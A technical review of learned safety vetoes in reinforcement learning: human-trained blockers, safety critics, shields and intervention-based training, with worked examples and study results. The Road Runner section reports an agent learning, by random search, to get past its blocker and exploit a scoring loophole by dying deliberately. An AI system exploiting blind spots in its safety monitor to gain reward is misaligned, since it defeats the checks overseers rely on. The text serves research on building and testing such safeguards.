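# Learned Safety Critics and Human-Trained Blockers That Override a Task Policy

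## What a learned veto is and what it consists of

A learned veto is a trained model that checks each action an AI agent is about to take and stops the ones that look dangerous. Most work on such vetoes comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and collecting rewards. An agent in a video game can die a million times without harming anyone, but errors by a robot arm in a kitchen or a car on a road can injure people or wreck equipment, even on the first day of training.

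### The loop and the veto rule

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in a *state*, such as the position and speed of a car, and the agent picks an *action*, such as a steering angle and a brake pressure. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and returns a *reward*, a number that measures progress on the task. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network, trained to collect as much reward as possible over time. The *task policy* is the part of the agent that chooses actions to earn reward.

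A veto sits between the task policy and the environment. The task policy proposes an action, and the veto computes a danger score for that action in that state. If the score is at most a certain threshold, the proposal goes through unchanged. If it is higher, the system executes something else, the *fallback*. With $D$ for the danger score and $\tau$ for the threshold, the rule is:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } D(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \tau \\ a_t^{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

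A veto and its fallback together form a *safety filter*, a term from control engineering. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the designs used in that field. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the same rule with the sign reversed. Their monitor computes a safety margin, and the proposal passes if the margin is above a minimum. They add that researchers have worked mostly on the monitor and the fallback and rather little on how control is handed over, so most filters simply switch between the proposed action and the fallback.

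The fallback can range from a simple command such as "brake" to a second trained policy. Some systems have no fallback. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the safety-filter scheme to AI agents and observes that existing guardrails for language models typically detect danger without prescribing what to do next. Doing nothing can be harmful when a machine is in motion. For example, a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning.

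Under certain conditions, a safety filter provably keeps a system safe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a tutorial on the control-theoretic side of the subject, states these conditions roughly as follows. The system must start inside a set of states within which the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely. The filter must reject every proposal that fails the monitor's check, and the fallback must always pass that check. Each step then ends inside the set, whether the system executed the proposal or the fallback, and the same argument applies to the next step.

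With a learned veto, the proof no longer holds because the danger score is an estimate from data. *FAITH* (2026), which learns its filter without a known model of the dynamics, describes its score as a practical estimate of safety and not a formal certificate. The quality of the estimate depends on what was in the data. A neural network returns a score for any input, including one unlike anything in its training set, and the score doesn't indicate when it is a guess.

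### Three kinds of learned veto

The most direct way to obtain a danger score is to copy a person's judgement. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch an agent play Atari games and block its catastrophic actions. Each proposed action became a training example, labelled with the human's decision to block or allow it. A classifier learned to reproduce these decisions and then took over from the human. Such a classifier is called a *blocker*, and its danger score is its confidence that the overseer would have stepped in. Saunders and colleagues count as a catastrophe any action that the overseer finds unacceptable under all circumstances, even at the start of training. For an agent learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian would be a catastrophe, but driving very slowly would not.

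*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) replaces a human's judgement of the current action with a learned prediction. Its *safety critic* estimates the probability that the agent will eventually fail if it takes a given action now, with a discount that makes distant failures count for less. Nobody has to label individual actions, because the critic learns from a signal that marks a failure once it has occurred, such as a robot falling or dropping an object. Training propagates that signal back to the actions that came before. When the agent acts, the method sets the probability of every action whose estimated failure probability exceeds a threshold to zero and samples from the rest, so the fallback is another action from the same task policy.

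A third design pairs the critic with a second policy. In Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues' *Recovery RL* (2020), when the critic scores a proposed action too high, control switches to a *recovery policy* trained to lower the critic's estimate. The task policy still optimises only reward.

Training a blocker requires an overseer who can recognise danger before it arrives and has hours to watch the agent. Training a critic requires examples of failure, real or simulated. A recovery policy requires those failures too, along with experience of states close to failure from which the agent could still recover.

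### Why learn the veto at all

Engineers can also build a veto from explicit rules when possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a *shield* from a safety rule in temporal logic (a formal language for what must always or never happen over time) and a simplified model of how the environment can behave. The algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment. It finds all the states from which the agent can keep the rule no matter what the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that keep the agent within those states. The great advantage of this method is that the agent will not break the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows.

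Their running example is a hot-water tank that must neither overflow at 100 litres nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because from 94, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100. This limit follows from the rule and the model, so no engineer had to specify it.

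As long as its model is accurate, the shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation and allows all others. That guarantee fails if the model is wrong. For example, if the valve actually admits 3 litres a second, the shield would still open it at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could hold 102. Gao and colleagues make the same point about robots, where an accurate model is hard to obtain for any task that involves touching and moving objects.

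The case for learning a veto is that recognising a failure is easier than specifying the conditions that lead to it. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. Anyone can tell that a carton has tipped over, but it is hard to write down in advance which arm movements will tip it when the robot has only a camera image to go on. Srinivasan and colleagues base their argument on the same difference, and Saunders and colleagues add that hand-coded checks do not scale to domains where accidents come in many forms.

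There is some direct evidence that relying on a dynamics model makes a safety critic less robust. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares a critic that rates only states, and so needs a nominal dynamics model to predict where an action leads, with a critic that rates state and action together. The state-only critic did clearly worse under perturbations and changes of domain because the nominal model no longer matched the system. The state-action critic was more sensitive to large and frequent noise in the actions. Both critics were learned, so the comparison provides little evidence about how either would fare against a full hand-built shield.

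Subtracting a large penalty from the reward after an accident is simpler than using a veto, but the penalty comes too late to prevent that accident. Before it, a model-free agent, meaning one that learns from the outcomes of its actions without a model to predict them, has no experience that distinguishes the fatal action from harmless ones unless it has already tried something similar. Increasing the penalty strengthens what the agent learns but doesn't make it learn sooner. Cao and colleagues raise the same objection to the wider family of methods that treat safety as a soft constraint. Gao and colleagues note that even a strict budget on expected harm limits only an average and doesn't protect any single run.

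The objection also applies, in a milder form, to safety critics, since they too learn from failures. Srinivasan and colleagues concede that learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states, and they train the critic in a pre-training environment where failures are tolerable. Thananjeyan and colleagues start from recorded violations, which people can collect under supervision. In both cases the first accident still happens, in a simulator or under controlled conditions, and what the veto learns there must then transfer to the setting where accidents matter. Only the blocker's training labels can be collected without any accident, provided the human overseer never makes a mistake.

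### Misses, false blocks and distribution shift

A *miss*, or false negative, is a dangerous action that the veto lets through. A *false block*, or false positive, is a safe action that it stops. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Saunders and colleagues accepted many false blocks to push misses towards zero.

When danger is rare, that choice can produce more false blocks than one might expect. If one proposed action in 10,000 is dangerous and the veto wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the safe ones, there will be about 100 false blocks for every dangerous action proposed. A model that never blocked anything would be right 99.99 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure here.

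False blocks are also hard to count in operation because nobody observes what the blocked action would have done. If no accident follows a block, the veto may have prevented one, or the action may have been safe. Gao and colleagues warn against calling an alarm false merely because the intervention that followed it prevented the failure.

Error rates measured on the training data hold only for similar data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the states and actions in the training data and those the veto receives in use. It can come from a change in the environment, such as a new room or a worn tyre, but it can also occur when the environment stays the same. As the task policy learns, it reaches new states and proposes new actions, so a blocker trained on the policy's early mistakes later has to classify more skilful behaviour. Moving the blocker to a different agent has a similar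 effect.

The interventions themselves add to the problem. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) deals with robots run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. When a safety filter corrects such a robot, the corrected action may be one that never occurs in the demonstrations the task policy learned from. The robot ends up in an unfamiliar state where the task policy's next proposals become unreliable, so the filter can receive the worst proposals right after a correction.

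### How early the decisive error comes

Whether a veto can help depends on how long before the accident the agent makes its decisive mistake. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff. To add some illustrative numbers, suppose the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second each second, and the policy chooses an action ten times a second. At 1 metre per second, the car needs 10 centimetres to stop, the distance it covers in one step, so replacing the last action with "brake" is just enough. At 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres to stop and covers 2 metres per step, so the last chance to brake comes 20 steps before the edge, and after that no available action can keep the car from going over.

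The slow car faces what Saunders and colleagues call a *locally avoidable* catastrophe, one that changing the last action can still avert. The fast car's catastrophe is *non-local*. To stop the fast car in time, a human would have to block an action while the road ahead still looks clear, and do so consistently enough for a classifier to learn the pattern. Saunders and colleagues restricted their experiments to locally avoidable catastrophes because the overseer then needs no skill at the task and only has to notice that something bad is about to happen. They say that driving involves both kinds and expect their scheme to be more useful for the local ones.

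A filter that checks only whether the present state is acceptable fails in the same way. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) make this criticism of conventional filters built on control barrier functions, formulas that limit how fast a system may approach the boundary of its safe region. When brakes or motors have limited force, an action can satisfy the formula now and still leave no way to recover later. Shields avoid this problem, as long as their model is right, by working backwards from the forbidden states. A safety critic is meant to learn to do the same from examples, so it has to be accurate even 40 metres from the cliff, where the state looks nothing like a crash and the training signal arrives only indirectly.

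### The decisions a builder has to make

Building a learned veto involves the following choices, roughly in this order, because each one limits the options for the next.

1. What counts as a catastrophe, and how many steps before it the decisive error falls. If the answer is more than one or two, a classifier that imitates last-moment rescues will act too late.
2. Where the examples of danger come from: a human overseer, a simulator, or records of past failures. This settles which states the veto will have any data about.
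3. What the model takes as input and what it predicts. A blocker predicts a person's decision and a critic predicts a later failure, from sensor readings, raw images or the compressed description inside a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what will follow an action.
4. What the system executes after a veto, and whether that fallback is safe in every state where the veto might call on it.
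5. Where to put the threshold, given what a miss costs, what a false block costs, and how rare the danger is.
6. What the task policy learns from a step on which the veto overruled it. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss either penalising the rejected proposal or crediting it with the reward that the substitute earned, and under both schemes their shield has to stay in place after training ends.
7. How to test the veto on states that its training data never covered, and what the system should do when it meets one in use. Gao and colleagues ask designers to state which constraints a filter enforces, what it assumes about sensors and dynamics, how fast it must respond, and what computing resources it needs to do so.

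## Training a blocker on human interventions

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues published their procedure for training a blocker, called human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). Later systems have built on it directly, and its successes and failures still show what a blocker can and cannot do.

### From a watching person to a classifier

At every step, the human overseer sees the current screen and the agent's proposed action. When the overseer blocks an action, they send a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward it would have earned. Allowing an action also produces a label, and most of the dataset consists of allowed actions.

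The person keeps watching until the classifier does well on data held out from training. The blocker then takes over permanently.

In the experiments, the oversight phase lasted 4.5 hours per game, with the game slowed down so that a human could keep up. Two of the four authors acted as overseers. They then paused the game, trained the blocker, and let the agent continue at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours with the blocker in place of the human. The blocker was a small convolutional network, the usual type of neural network for images. Its input was a colour image of 105 by 80 pixels, while the agents in two of the three games received greyscale images of 42 by 42 pixels, so in those games the blocker could pick up details that the agent could not.

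Ideally the blocker would also learn which safe action the person substitutes for a dangerous one. Saunders and colleagues avoided that harder learning problem and wrote a replacement rule for each game:

- In Pong, the replacement is always "up".
- In Space Invaders, the agent's own action goes through with the "fire" part removed.
- In Road Runner, there is no fixed replacement. The agent takes a penalty and has to choose again until it proposes something the blocker accepts.

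The Road Runner rule needs an exception, because the game would halt if the blocker rejected every action. The blocker therefore always allows the action with the lowest danger score, even if every available action looks dangerous.

### Results in three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues had to choose what would count as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle into a zone near the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the normal game. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level.

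Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a human and then the blocker oversaw them, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The aim was zero, but at the lower rate an agent still dies about 1,000 times in 10 million frames.

Other agents received the penalty for a catastrophe but were no longer blocked once the human had left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward an agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the ones without oversight, but their catastrophe rate never appeared to approach zero.

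To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong agent still proposed a catastrophic action with the blocker in place. They varied whether the agent picked its actions partly at random and whether its network was still learning.

| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the likeliest action | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
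| Partly random | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the likeliest action | Off | 0 (0) |

When random choice was removed but learning continued, the rate rose. It fell only when learning stopped, which suggests that random choice was not the main cause. The researchers concluded that the agent was forgetting. An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops seeing examples of it, and further training on other experience gradually overwrites what it learned. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent of this kind continues to need its blocker, however well it has behaved so far.

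The Pong blocker also worked on agents that weren't used to train it. Saunders and colleagues tested it on versions of the original agent with different network designs, an agent trained with a different algorithm, and an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game. This is good evidence that a blocker can be reused with new agents, but Pong is an easy case. The catastrophe depends on where one paddle is, and the screen looks much the same whichever agent is playing. The tests changed only the agent, so they don't show how a blocker would do on an unseen map.

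### How the Road Runner agent got past its blocker

The Road Runner result of 0.0001 came from a second attempt. The first blocker failed because of how the game awards points. The player scores by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level and earns more there than it would on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Researchers already knew that reinforcement learning agents discover this "score exploit". A blocker that stops every death on the first level should make the exploit impossible.

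At first the blocker seemed to work and deaths were rare, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the blocker still stopped the usual form of the exploit, but the agent had learned another form, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. That position looks different from the rest of the game, which the authors presume is why the blocker failed to recognise the danger. In preliminary runs, agents had found other gaps in an even earlier version of the blocker.

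The agent didn't need any concept of a blocker to do this. It explored partly at random, and whenever the blocker failed to prevent a death that earned extra points, training made that kind of death more likely. Saunders and colleagues call this a random search for *adversarial examples*, meaning inputs that a classifier gets wrong. A blocker's error rate on past data is a poor guide to how often it will fail under such a search, because the agent will repeat the errors that earn it points. A test that ended after 10 million frames would have missed the problem.

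The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 deaths per frame. This suggests that human labelling mistakes caused at least some of the deaths, and not only a strange corner of the screen. But the researchers looked for those mistakes because the agent had been dying. Where deaths are real, the labels would have to be checked before the agent is allowed to act. The researchers also propose further rounds of human oversight as the agent's behaviour changes, although their experiments used a single round.

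### How many hours a person has to watch

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the human time a blocker needs:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophe examples needed to train the classifier, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophes were enough. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

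The figure is this low only because the agent was careless early in training. After about 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and only one observation in roughly 100,000 was catastrophic. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of continuous watching or some 330 eight-hour working days, to teach the classifier a very simple concept.

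The safer the agent, the longer a human must watch it to collect enough dangerous mistakes to train its blocker. This is a problem because the agents most worth deploying seldom make such mistakes. Improving the agent can make this problem worse, because an agent that learns from less data may reach the dangerous parts of a game sooner but also stops making the mistakes sooner, so it produces fewer examples for the blocker.

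Besides danger being rare, an agent under oversight may avoid the places where it occurs. In Space Invaders, after the person had blocked a few shots at the left barrier, the agent learned to stay to the left of it, where it would not be penalised. For many episodes it never went near the middle or right barriers, so the person could not label shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for the agent to reach those barriers on its own would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with it in the centre or on the right. They could do this because the game was easy to reset and they knew where the barriers were.

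For larger games, human oversight would take impractically long. In Montezuma's Revenge, a learning agent of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. The authors estimate that overseeing it would take a year or more, and at the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame it would take about two and a half years without a break. They suggest several ways to reduce this time, including classifiers that need fewer examples, agents that seek out catastrophes early on, and calling the human only when the agent nears danger or unfamiliar ground. Seeking out catastrophes would reduce $\rho$, the largest term in the formula, but in the real world it would also give the overseer many more chances to miss one.

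### Collecting the labels under a different policy

The watched agent determines what the blocker learns from, so one option is to choose that agent more carefully. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019), the person watched a model-based policy. The system first used 50 episodes of random behaviour to learn to predict the next state and reward. It then chose actions by generating many random action sequences, predicting the outcome of each, and carrying out the first step of the best one. The person blocked unsafe actions through a web interface for at most 1,000 steps, and then a blocker trained on those decisions took over. The system later used its successful episodes to give an ordinary model-free agent a head start.

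In one of Prakash and colleagues' two test environments, the agent has to cross a small island without stepping into the water. They trained blockers on different amounts of data from the two kinds of policy and tested them on held-out examples. *Recall* is the share of dangerous actions that the blocker stops, and *precision* is the share of blocked actions that are dangerous.

| Labelled steps | Model-based: recall | Model-based: precision | Model-free: recall | Model-free: precision |
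|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 69.4% | 98% | 53% |
| 750 | 92% | 80% | 100% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 81% | 96% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |

The four recall values average 98.0 per cent for the model-based data and 98.5 per cent for the model-free data, although the authors write that the model-based data gave the higher recall on average. The model-based data improved precision instead. The reported accuracy figures imply that about half of the test examples were dangerous. At 750 steps, the blocker trained on model-free data missed no dangerous actions because it blocked almost everything, and it must have stopped nearly nine in ten of the safe actions too.

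A blocker with perfect recall on held-out data can still fail in use, even in a world of four actions and 32-by-32-pixel images. For the full training runs, Prakash and colleagues used blockers trained on 1,000 steps. On the island, the model-based blocker of that size had caught every dangerous action in the test, but their agent still ended up in the water 22 times with a blocker, compared with 100 times without one. A purely model-free agent went in 157 times with a blocker and 188 times without. Prakash and colleagues say that it is very difficult to train a blocker for every possible state, especially for states the agent has never encountered.

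A learned model of the environment can also help when the last action before a catastrophe comes too late to avert it. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies a blocker trained on human judgements to predicted states. At each step, the system predicts the states that the current policy will reach over the next several steps. Four separately trained blockers rate each predicted state, and their ratings are averaged. If the worst average is above the threshold, a planner replaces the action the agent is about to take. A human label for a state just before a crash can therefore stop an action well before the crash, as long as the predictions are right. Xu and colleagues report that their system had fewer catastrophes on simulated control tasks than their baselines, which included a version of HIRL.

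### Late takeovers and the actions that caused them

The Atari overseers saw every proposed action before it took effect and had most of a second to judge it. With a moving robot or car, nobody can approve each action. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) therefore assumes that the person must decide whether to step in without knowing what the robot is about to do. The person watches, takes the controls when something seems wrong, and hands them back later. The recording shows when the takeover began, but not which earlier action made it necessary.

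Most recent research on this problem uses human takeovers to improve the task policy rather than to train a blocker. But anyone training a blocker on recordings of these takeovers faces the same difficulty with the labels.

The obvious approach is to have the policy copy whatever the person did after taking over. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, point out what is wrong with this, using the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes, when it should have learned to stay out of that situation. Their method ignores the question of whether the correction was any good and treats the takeover itself as the signal. The step just before a takeover earns a reward of −1, every other step earns 0, and ordinary reinforcement learning does the rest. The value the agent learns for an action $a$ in a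 state $s$ is then

$$Q(s,a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \,\mathbf{1}\{\text{takeover follows step } t+k\}\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. Apart from the minus sign, this looks very much like a safety critic, with takeovers in place of failures. With a discount of 0.99, a takeover 20 steps away still counts for about 0.82.

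This works only if the timing of the takeover is informative. Luo and colleagues tested that with simulated overseers. Some took over at random, while others usually took over when their own action was better than the agent's by a set margin, according to a reference estimate. On a simulated walking task, with an overseer who could reach only about 20 per cent of the reference score, the agent reached 103 per cent when takeovers were timed by that margin and 19 per cent when they were random. Copying the same overseer's corrections brought it to 12 per cent. A person then supervised a real robot arm as it learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, it succeeded every time.

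Later results have been less encouraging. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated robot tasks. RLIF failed to learn either task within its budget of 8,000 to 12,000 steps. Korkmaz and Bıyık also found RLIF unreliable on small amounts of data and suspect that it had too few samples. One label per takeover is very little to learn from, and the learner still has to work out how many of the earlier actions were to blame.

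One can make an assumption about that instead. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over a fixed number of steps before the takeover and shrinks it with distance:

$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda\,\rho^{\,i}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, I-1$$

In this formula $\rho$ is a decay rate between 0 and 1, unrelated to the ratio in the labour formula. With $\lambda = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and three steps, the penalties are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, counting back from the takeover. Earlier actions get smaller penalties on the assumption that they are less likely to have led to the takeover. This is reasonable when the overseer reacts quickly, but when the overseer is slow, the largest penalty falls on the wrong step. If a robot acts ten times a second and the overseer reacts a second late, the takeover comes ten steps after the mistake, when the robot may already be doing the best it can.

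Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how much delayed interventions harm learning. They trained a simulated humanoid to copy corrections from a programmed overseer whose reaction time they could control. With datasets of equal size, the humanoid earned a reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays, and its rate of early termination roughly tripled from the shortest delays to the longest. In their driving experiments, human overseers delayed without being prompted to. Some failed to react in time, others waited to see whether the car would recover by itself, and some took over too late to prevent the crash.

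One remedy for late interventions is to ask the person afterwards how late each one was, on a scale of 1 to 4. Grade 1 is a minor mistake, grade 2 is a mistake that would cause a crash within ten steps or waste a clear opportunity, grade 3 is a situation that needed immediate action, and grade 4 is a crash that had already happened or could no longer be stopped. The grades indicate how much the person tolerated before stepping in, so stretches of driving can be compared. If one person intervenes in one stretch, and an equally or less tolerant person leaves another stretch alone, the first must have been worse. From many such pairs, the system learns a cost for each action without anyone having to identify which action was at fault.

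On a simulated four-lane highway, the policy trained with this cost crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of runs, compared with 85 per cent for a policy that only copied the corrections. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the overseers' grades with rough preset ones, the rate rose to 58 per cent. It was 99 per cent when they used the comparisons alone, without an additional training signal based on how far an action departs from the expert's.

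### Silence and differences between overseers

HIRL counts every action the person lets through as safe. This is defensible when the person has examined each action, but it can fail badly when the person is only watching a robot work. Zhu and colleagues tested an older method that labels states shortly before a takeover as bad and states outside that window as good. On the highway, it produced the fastest driving, but the car crashed or left the road in every run. Because the overseers often reacted late or not at all, many of the states labeled good had been dangerous. A blocker trained on such labels would learn not to intervene in those states.

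Korkmaz and Bıyık try to model why a person stays silent. In their formula, the probability of an intervention depends on how much better the person's own action would be than the one they expect from the robot, minus the effort of stepping in:

$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_{\text{human}}) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a_{\text{expected}})] - c\big)$$

Here $Q$ measures how good an action is, $c$ is the effort of stepping in, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the person's action would be better than the robot's by 1. The person steps in 84 per cent of the time if $c = 0$ but only 16 per cent of the time if $c = 2$, although the robot behaves the same in both cases. A person may also not step in because they wrongly expected the robot to do something sensible, or because little was at stake. For example, when a robot moves quickly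 towards a jar at the edge of a counter, people are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic.

In simulation, the method did at least as well as the alternatives on four tasks after only 15 episodes. However, the simulated people decided when to intervene using the same formula that the method assumes, so the tests favored it.

Real people are harder to predict. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, about 200,000 steps in all. The quality of the robot's current action hardly differed between the moments when people stepped in and the moments when they didn't. People tended instead to step in when the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps. The researchers turned this pattern into a simple rule and tested it on data it had not been fitted to. The rule predicted 61 per cent of the interventions,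 but only 17.5 per cent of its alarms were correct, compared with 8.4 per cent for moments chosen at random. These figures imply that it flagged about 29 per cent of all steps. A neural network with access to the images might do better than this rule, which has only a handful of parameters.

This finding partly reflects the instructions, since participants had been asked to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress. A dataset of ordinary takeovers mixes catastrophes with merely poor performance, and a blocker trained on it will learn to stop a robot just for being slow. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) suggests a similar problem. The timing of physical corrections helped a robot guess a person's goal early on, but added little when the robot had to learn the finer constraints on the task, and a blocker has to learn constraints.

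The quality of corrections also varies from person to person. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the human's correction was better than the robot's action in 52 per cent of cases for one participant and 70 per cent for another. Across all participants, 30 per cent of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. These figures measure task progress, and people may well be more reliable at spotting an imminent collision. Still, a replacement action copied from a person needs checking as much as the decision to block does.

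Some researchers standardise how the overseer intervenes. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well robots learned, and gives the operator written rules. The operator controls the robot completely for the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets it explore within fixed safety limits until time runs out. If it fails five times in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. The same person supervised all the training, but the paper acknowledges that nobody can follow the rules strictly.

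Under those rules, a person can be expected not to intervene after a severe error, so the recordings would be poor training data for a blocker even though they suit a task policy. Someone collecting data for a blocker would instead need to intervene only for danger, do so as early as possible, and afterwards mark any moment that should have been stopped but wasn't. Having one person do all of this keeps the labels consistent, but the blocker also learns to miss whatever that person habitually overlooks.

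## Training a safety critic to predict future failure

A safety critic learns from failures rather than from human interventions, so it avoids the problem of badly timed interventions. During training, it must learn how much risk to assign to each action that led up to a failure.

### The risk equation

Let $K$ be the number of steps from now until the agent fails. The critic's score is the expected value of $\gamma^K$, where the discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and a run without a failure contributes zero. If the current state is already a failure, then $K = 0$ and the score is 1. Otherwise the failure is one step further away than it will be from the next state, so the score is $\gamma$ times the next state's score. With $c = 1$ for a failed state and $c = 0$ for any other, both cases fit into one equation:

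$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the next action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over randomness in the environment and the policy. Srinivasan and colleagues based their method, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), on this equation.

The factor $(1-c)$ stops the recursion at the first failure. Without it, a robot lying on the floor would count as failing again at every step, and its score would grow towards $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. The factor keeps every score between 0 and 1, because each score is either 1 or a discounted average of other scores in that range. The score can therefore be compared with a threshold such as 0.1.

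To train the critic, the system takes a recorded step, computes the right-hand side as a target using a slowly updated copy of the network, and adjusts the network to bring its score closer to that target. At first, only actions that lead straight into a failure get high targets. Once the network has learned those, the actions one step earlier get high targets too, and so on. Errors in the network's estimates spread to earlier steps in the same way.

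### How the discount changes what a threshold blocks

Suppose an action makes failure certain, but only some steps later. A perfectly trained critic gives it the following scores:

| Steps until certain failure | γ = 0.65 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

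Suppose the veto blocks any action that scores above 0.2. With a discount of 0.9, an action that leads to certain failure in five steps scores 0.59, so the veto blocks it. With a discount of 0.65, an equally accurate critic scores the same action 0.12, so the veto allows it. At this threshold, the veto can block an action that makes failure certain up to 15 steps before the failure with a discount of 0.9, but only up to three steps before it with a discount of 0.65. For the fast car that had to start braking 20 steps before the cliff, the critic would need a discount above 0.92.

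Srinivasan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1. Their discount was 0.7 in most experiments and 0.65 in one. With a discount of 0.7, a failure that is certain in seven steps scores about 0.08, which is below the threshold. Small risks that recur at every step can also score below it. With a discount of 0.65, a constant 5 per cent chance of failing at each step scores about 0.085, even though the chance of failing within 30 steps is 79 per cent. A score below 0.1 therefore doesn't mean the agent has less than a 10 per cent chance of failing in the episode.

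The score also combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would come. With a discount of 0.9, a score of 0.59 can mean certain failure in five steps or a 66 per cent chance of failure on the next step. *EigenSafe* (2025) similarly objects that the values of critics derived from control theory, some of which learn the worst safety margin the system will reach, don't inherently correspond to a probability of staying safe. It argues for critics calibrated to that probability, so that a designer can trade performance against safety without unnecessary caution.

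Raising the discount factor has drawbacks too, because the failure signal then has to pass through many more rounds of estimation and the training targets depend more heavily on what the agent does long after the action being evaluated.

### Whose behaviour the critic predicts

The risk equation contains the next action $a'$, so a score always depends on the policy that will choose it. Suppose an agent is standing beside a pit and considers staying where it is. If it will never step into the pit later, staying has a risk of 0. If its policy steps into the pit 30 per cent of the time, each decision to stay gives it another chance to fall, and with a discount of 0.9 the risk equation gives

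$$q = 0.9\,(0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7\,q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.66$$

A veto with a threshold of 0.2 would then block the agent from standing still, which is harmless in itself, because of what a reckless policy would do next.

A safety critic needs varied experience, including plenty of failures, and much of that experience comes from early policies that act almost at random. A critic trained on all of it would rate even cautious actions as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore let the current critic filter the policy's actions at each stage of data collection, then train the critic on the results. The critic learns to predict the risk of an action assuming that later actions will also be filtered, as they will be when the agent operates.

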